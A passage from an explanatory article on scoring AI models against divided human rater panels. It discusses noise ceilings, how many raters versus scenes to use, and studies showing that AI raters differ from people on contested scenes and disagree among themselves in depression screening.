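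A model shouldn't be scored against the distribution of raters' answers when a factual question has a known outcome. If it correctly predicts that the lorry's door will stay shut, it shouldn't lose points because the raters were unsure.

Total variation also needs a large panel. With five raters per scene, a model that correctly predicts 70 per cent every time would still get an average total variation of about 0.35, because the recorded shares vary by chance. With 50 raters, the average would be about 0.10. Cross-entropy doesn't have this bias, although it is also less precise with few raters.

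### More scenarios or more raters?

A budget of 1,000 ratings could pay for 1,000 scenes rated once, or 50 scenes rated by 20 people each. If the score is just the share of raters that the model matches, more scenes are better. With *K* raters per scene, all different people:

variance of the score = (*K* × variance between scenes + variance within scenes) ÷ total number of ratings

For a model at the ceiling in the opening example, the variance is 0.04 between scenes and 0.05 within them. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is therefore 0.9 percentage points if each rating is of a different scene, and 2.9 points if 50 scenes are rated 20 times each. But one rating per scene isn't enough to tell which scenes are contested, how high the ceiling is, or how well a model predicts a split.

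*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters per item, with simulated ratings based on five real datasets, including DICES. It compared a simulated model whose answers had the same distribution as the human raters' with one whose answers had added noise, and measured how many ratings a statistical test needs to tell the two apart. For every dataset, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item instead of the usual three to five. Scoring methods that use the whole distribution of ratings gained most from extra raters.

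These results may overstate the value of human raters. Each simulated model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters also gave the test more information about the models. In practice, a researcher can run a model 50 times on a scene without hiring 50 raters.

The simulation also drew each rating separately, so no rater was consistently strict or lenient. *Forest vs Tree* may therefore understate how many raters a real project needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. With one scoring method, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments.

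Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* warns that adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters. The warning is fair if the same five people rate everything, since a thousand more scenes won't show what a sixth person would have said. But adding scenes does help if new people rate them, because the raters' differences partly cancel out.

### Agreed and contested scenarios

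An overall score combines a model's mistakes on scenarios where all raters agree with unavoidable mismatches on those where they disagree. Reporting the two groups of scenarios separately shows which kind of mismatch a model produces.

Models often score better where people agree. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models with 12 Montreal residents, who described 100 street scenes on 30 dimensions, from the amount of vegetation to their overall impression. The best model averaged only 0.31 out of 1, but the models generally did better on dimensions with higher human agreement. Exceptions included economic activities, where people agreed well but the models' scores were middling, and spatial layout, where people agreed less but the models scored highly.

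Human disagreement lowers the noise ceiling, so even a model that is equally good at every dimension should score lower on the contested ones. This pattern therefore doesn't show that the models understood those dimensions less well. The reference answers were also rough, because each scene had only one to three raters. When raters could choose several labels, the reference standard kept every label that at least half of them had chosen, so with two raters it kept any label that either had chosen.

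A better comparison measures human agreement and model performance on the same scenes. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used AI to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, and asked people and 19 models to describe each version in a sentence. They defined the most important object as the one whose removal changed the descriptions most. Descriptions from two groups of five people pointed to the same object in 73 per cent of scenes, while the models matched people in 57 to 65 per cent. The table divides the scenes into quarters by how consistently individuals' descriptions pointed to the same object.

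| Human agreement | Models match people | People match people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 34% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 51% | 65% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 92% | 100% |

The gap between the models and people disappeared only in the lowest quarter. Given the number of objects in the scenes, guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so there was little human consensus for the models to match. In the third quarter, the models fell 25 points short of people, which disagreement between people can't explain. The models relied more than people did on an object's size and less on whether it was a person, which would be a dangerous bias in a traffic risk rater.

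The contrast between the quarters is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wen and colleagues sorted the scenes using descriptions from the same people whose agreement they then measured.

### Can AI raters stand in for a divided panel?

An AI rater that could replace one person on a panel can't necessarily replace the whole panel. Omar and colleagues simulated panels in which a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but replacing everyone with that model would erase the minority's view. They therefore propose a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

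Omar and colleagues also ran the test separately within demographic groups. On the 350 DICES conversations, four models passed with the full panel when each used its best prompt. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups, while the other three failed among Latinx raters. Those failures could reflect a real difference in how Latinx raters see safety, but even a good model is less likely to pass 13 tests than one. Human alpha in DICES is also only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test, and below about 0.1 even random answers can pass.

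To stand in for a whole panel, AI raters would have to disagree on the same items as people do, and the evidence that they do is weak. In Mushkani's study, people most often gave "accessible" and "comfortable" as their overall impression of a street, while several models overused "not applicable". The instructions may explain part of this. Mushkani (2026) points out in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* that the prompt told the models to use "not applicable" when unsure, but people had a separate "cannot judge" option. When GPT-4o rated visibility at junctions, the two human drivers were no more likely to disagree on the images where its answers varied than on other images. Omar and colleagues' test uses a single AI answer per item, and they leave the comparison of AI and human distributions to future work.

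AI raters can also disagree widely about people who seem to be clear cases. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, created 880 AI raters by combining 11 models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rater screened 189 people for depression from interview transcripts, and Lin compared the results with a questionnaire the people had filled in beforehand. The raters weren't unanimous about anyone. Even among the 540 that ranked people reasonably well, two raters picked at random disagreed on 40 per cent of the people on average. They disagreed as much about people who had reported few or no symptoms as about anyone else.

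Most of that disagreement came from differences in strictness. For any two raters A and B:

disagreement = |share A flags − share B flags| + 2 × (the smaller of the share only A flags and the share only B flags)

The first part accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points. Two typical raters built on different models ranked people about equally well, but one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80. Reversing the order of the answer letters, which has no clinical meaning, typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

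When Lin made every rater flag the same number of people, disagreement fell to 18 per cent. Raters now disagreed about only 9 per cent of the people with few or no symptoms, compared with 25 to 27 per cent of those above the questionnaire's cut-off. In a separate analysis, adjusting the raters' cut-offs using 40 people's questionnaire results reduced disagreement from 40 to 20 per cent and raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent.

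Some of the clear cases may not have looked clear in the transcripts. People can report few symptoms of depression on a questionnaire and then describe other distress in an interview, and the AI raters tended to flag people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. We don't know whether clinicians would have agreed more, because none rated the transcripts. The models were also fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may do better.

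A cautious clinic might accept the AI raters' majority verdict only when at least 80 per cent of them agree, and refer everyone else to a clinician. When Lin tried this after adjusting the cut-offs, the majority verdict was right for 86 per cent of the remaining people. But the rule set aside 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive on the questionnaire, compared with 22 of the 104 who hadn't. A test builder who discarded these contested cases instead of referring them would lose nearly half of the people the test is most meant to find.
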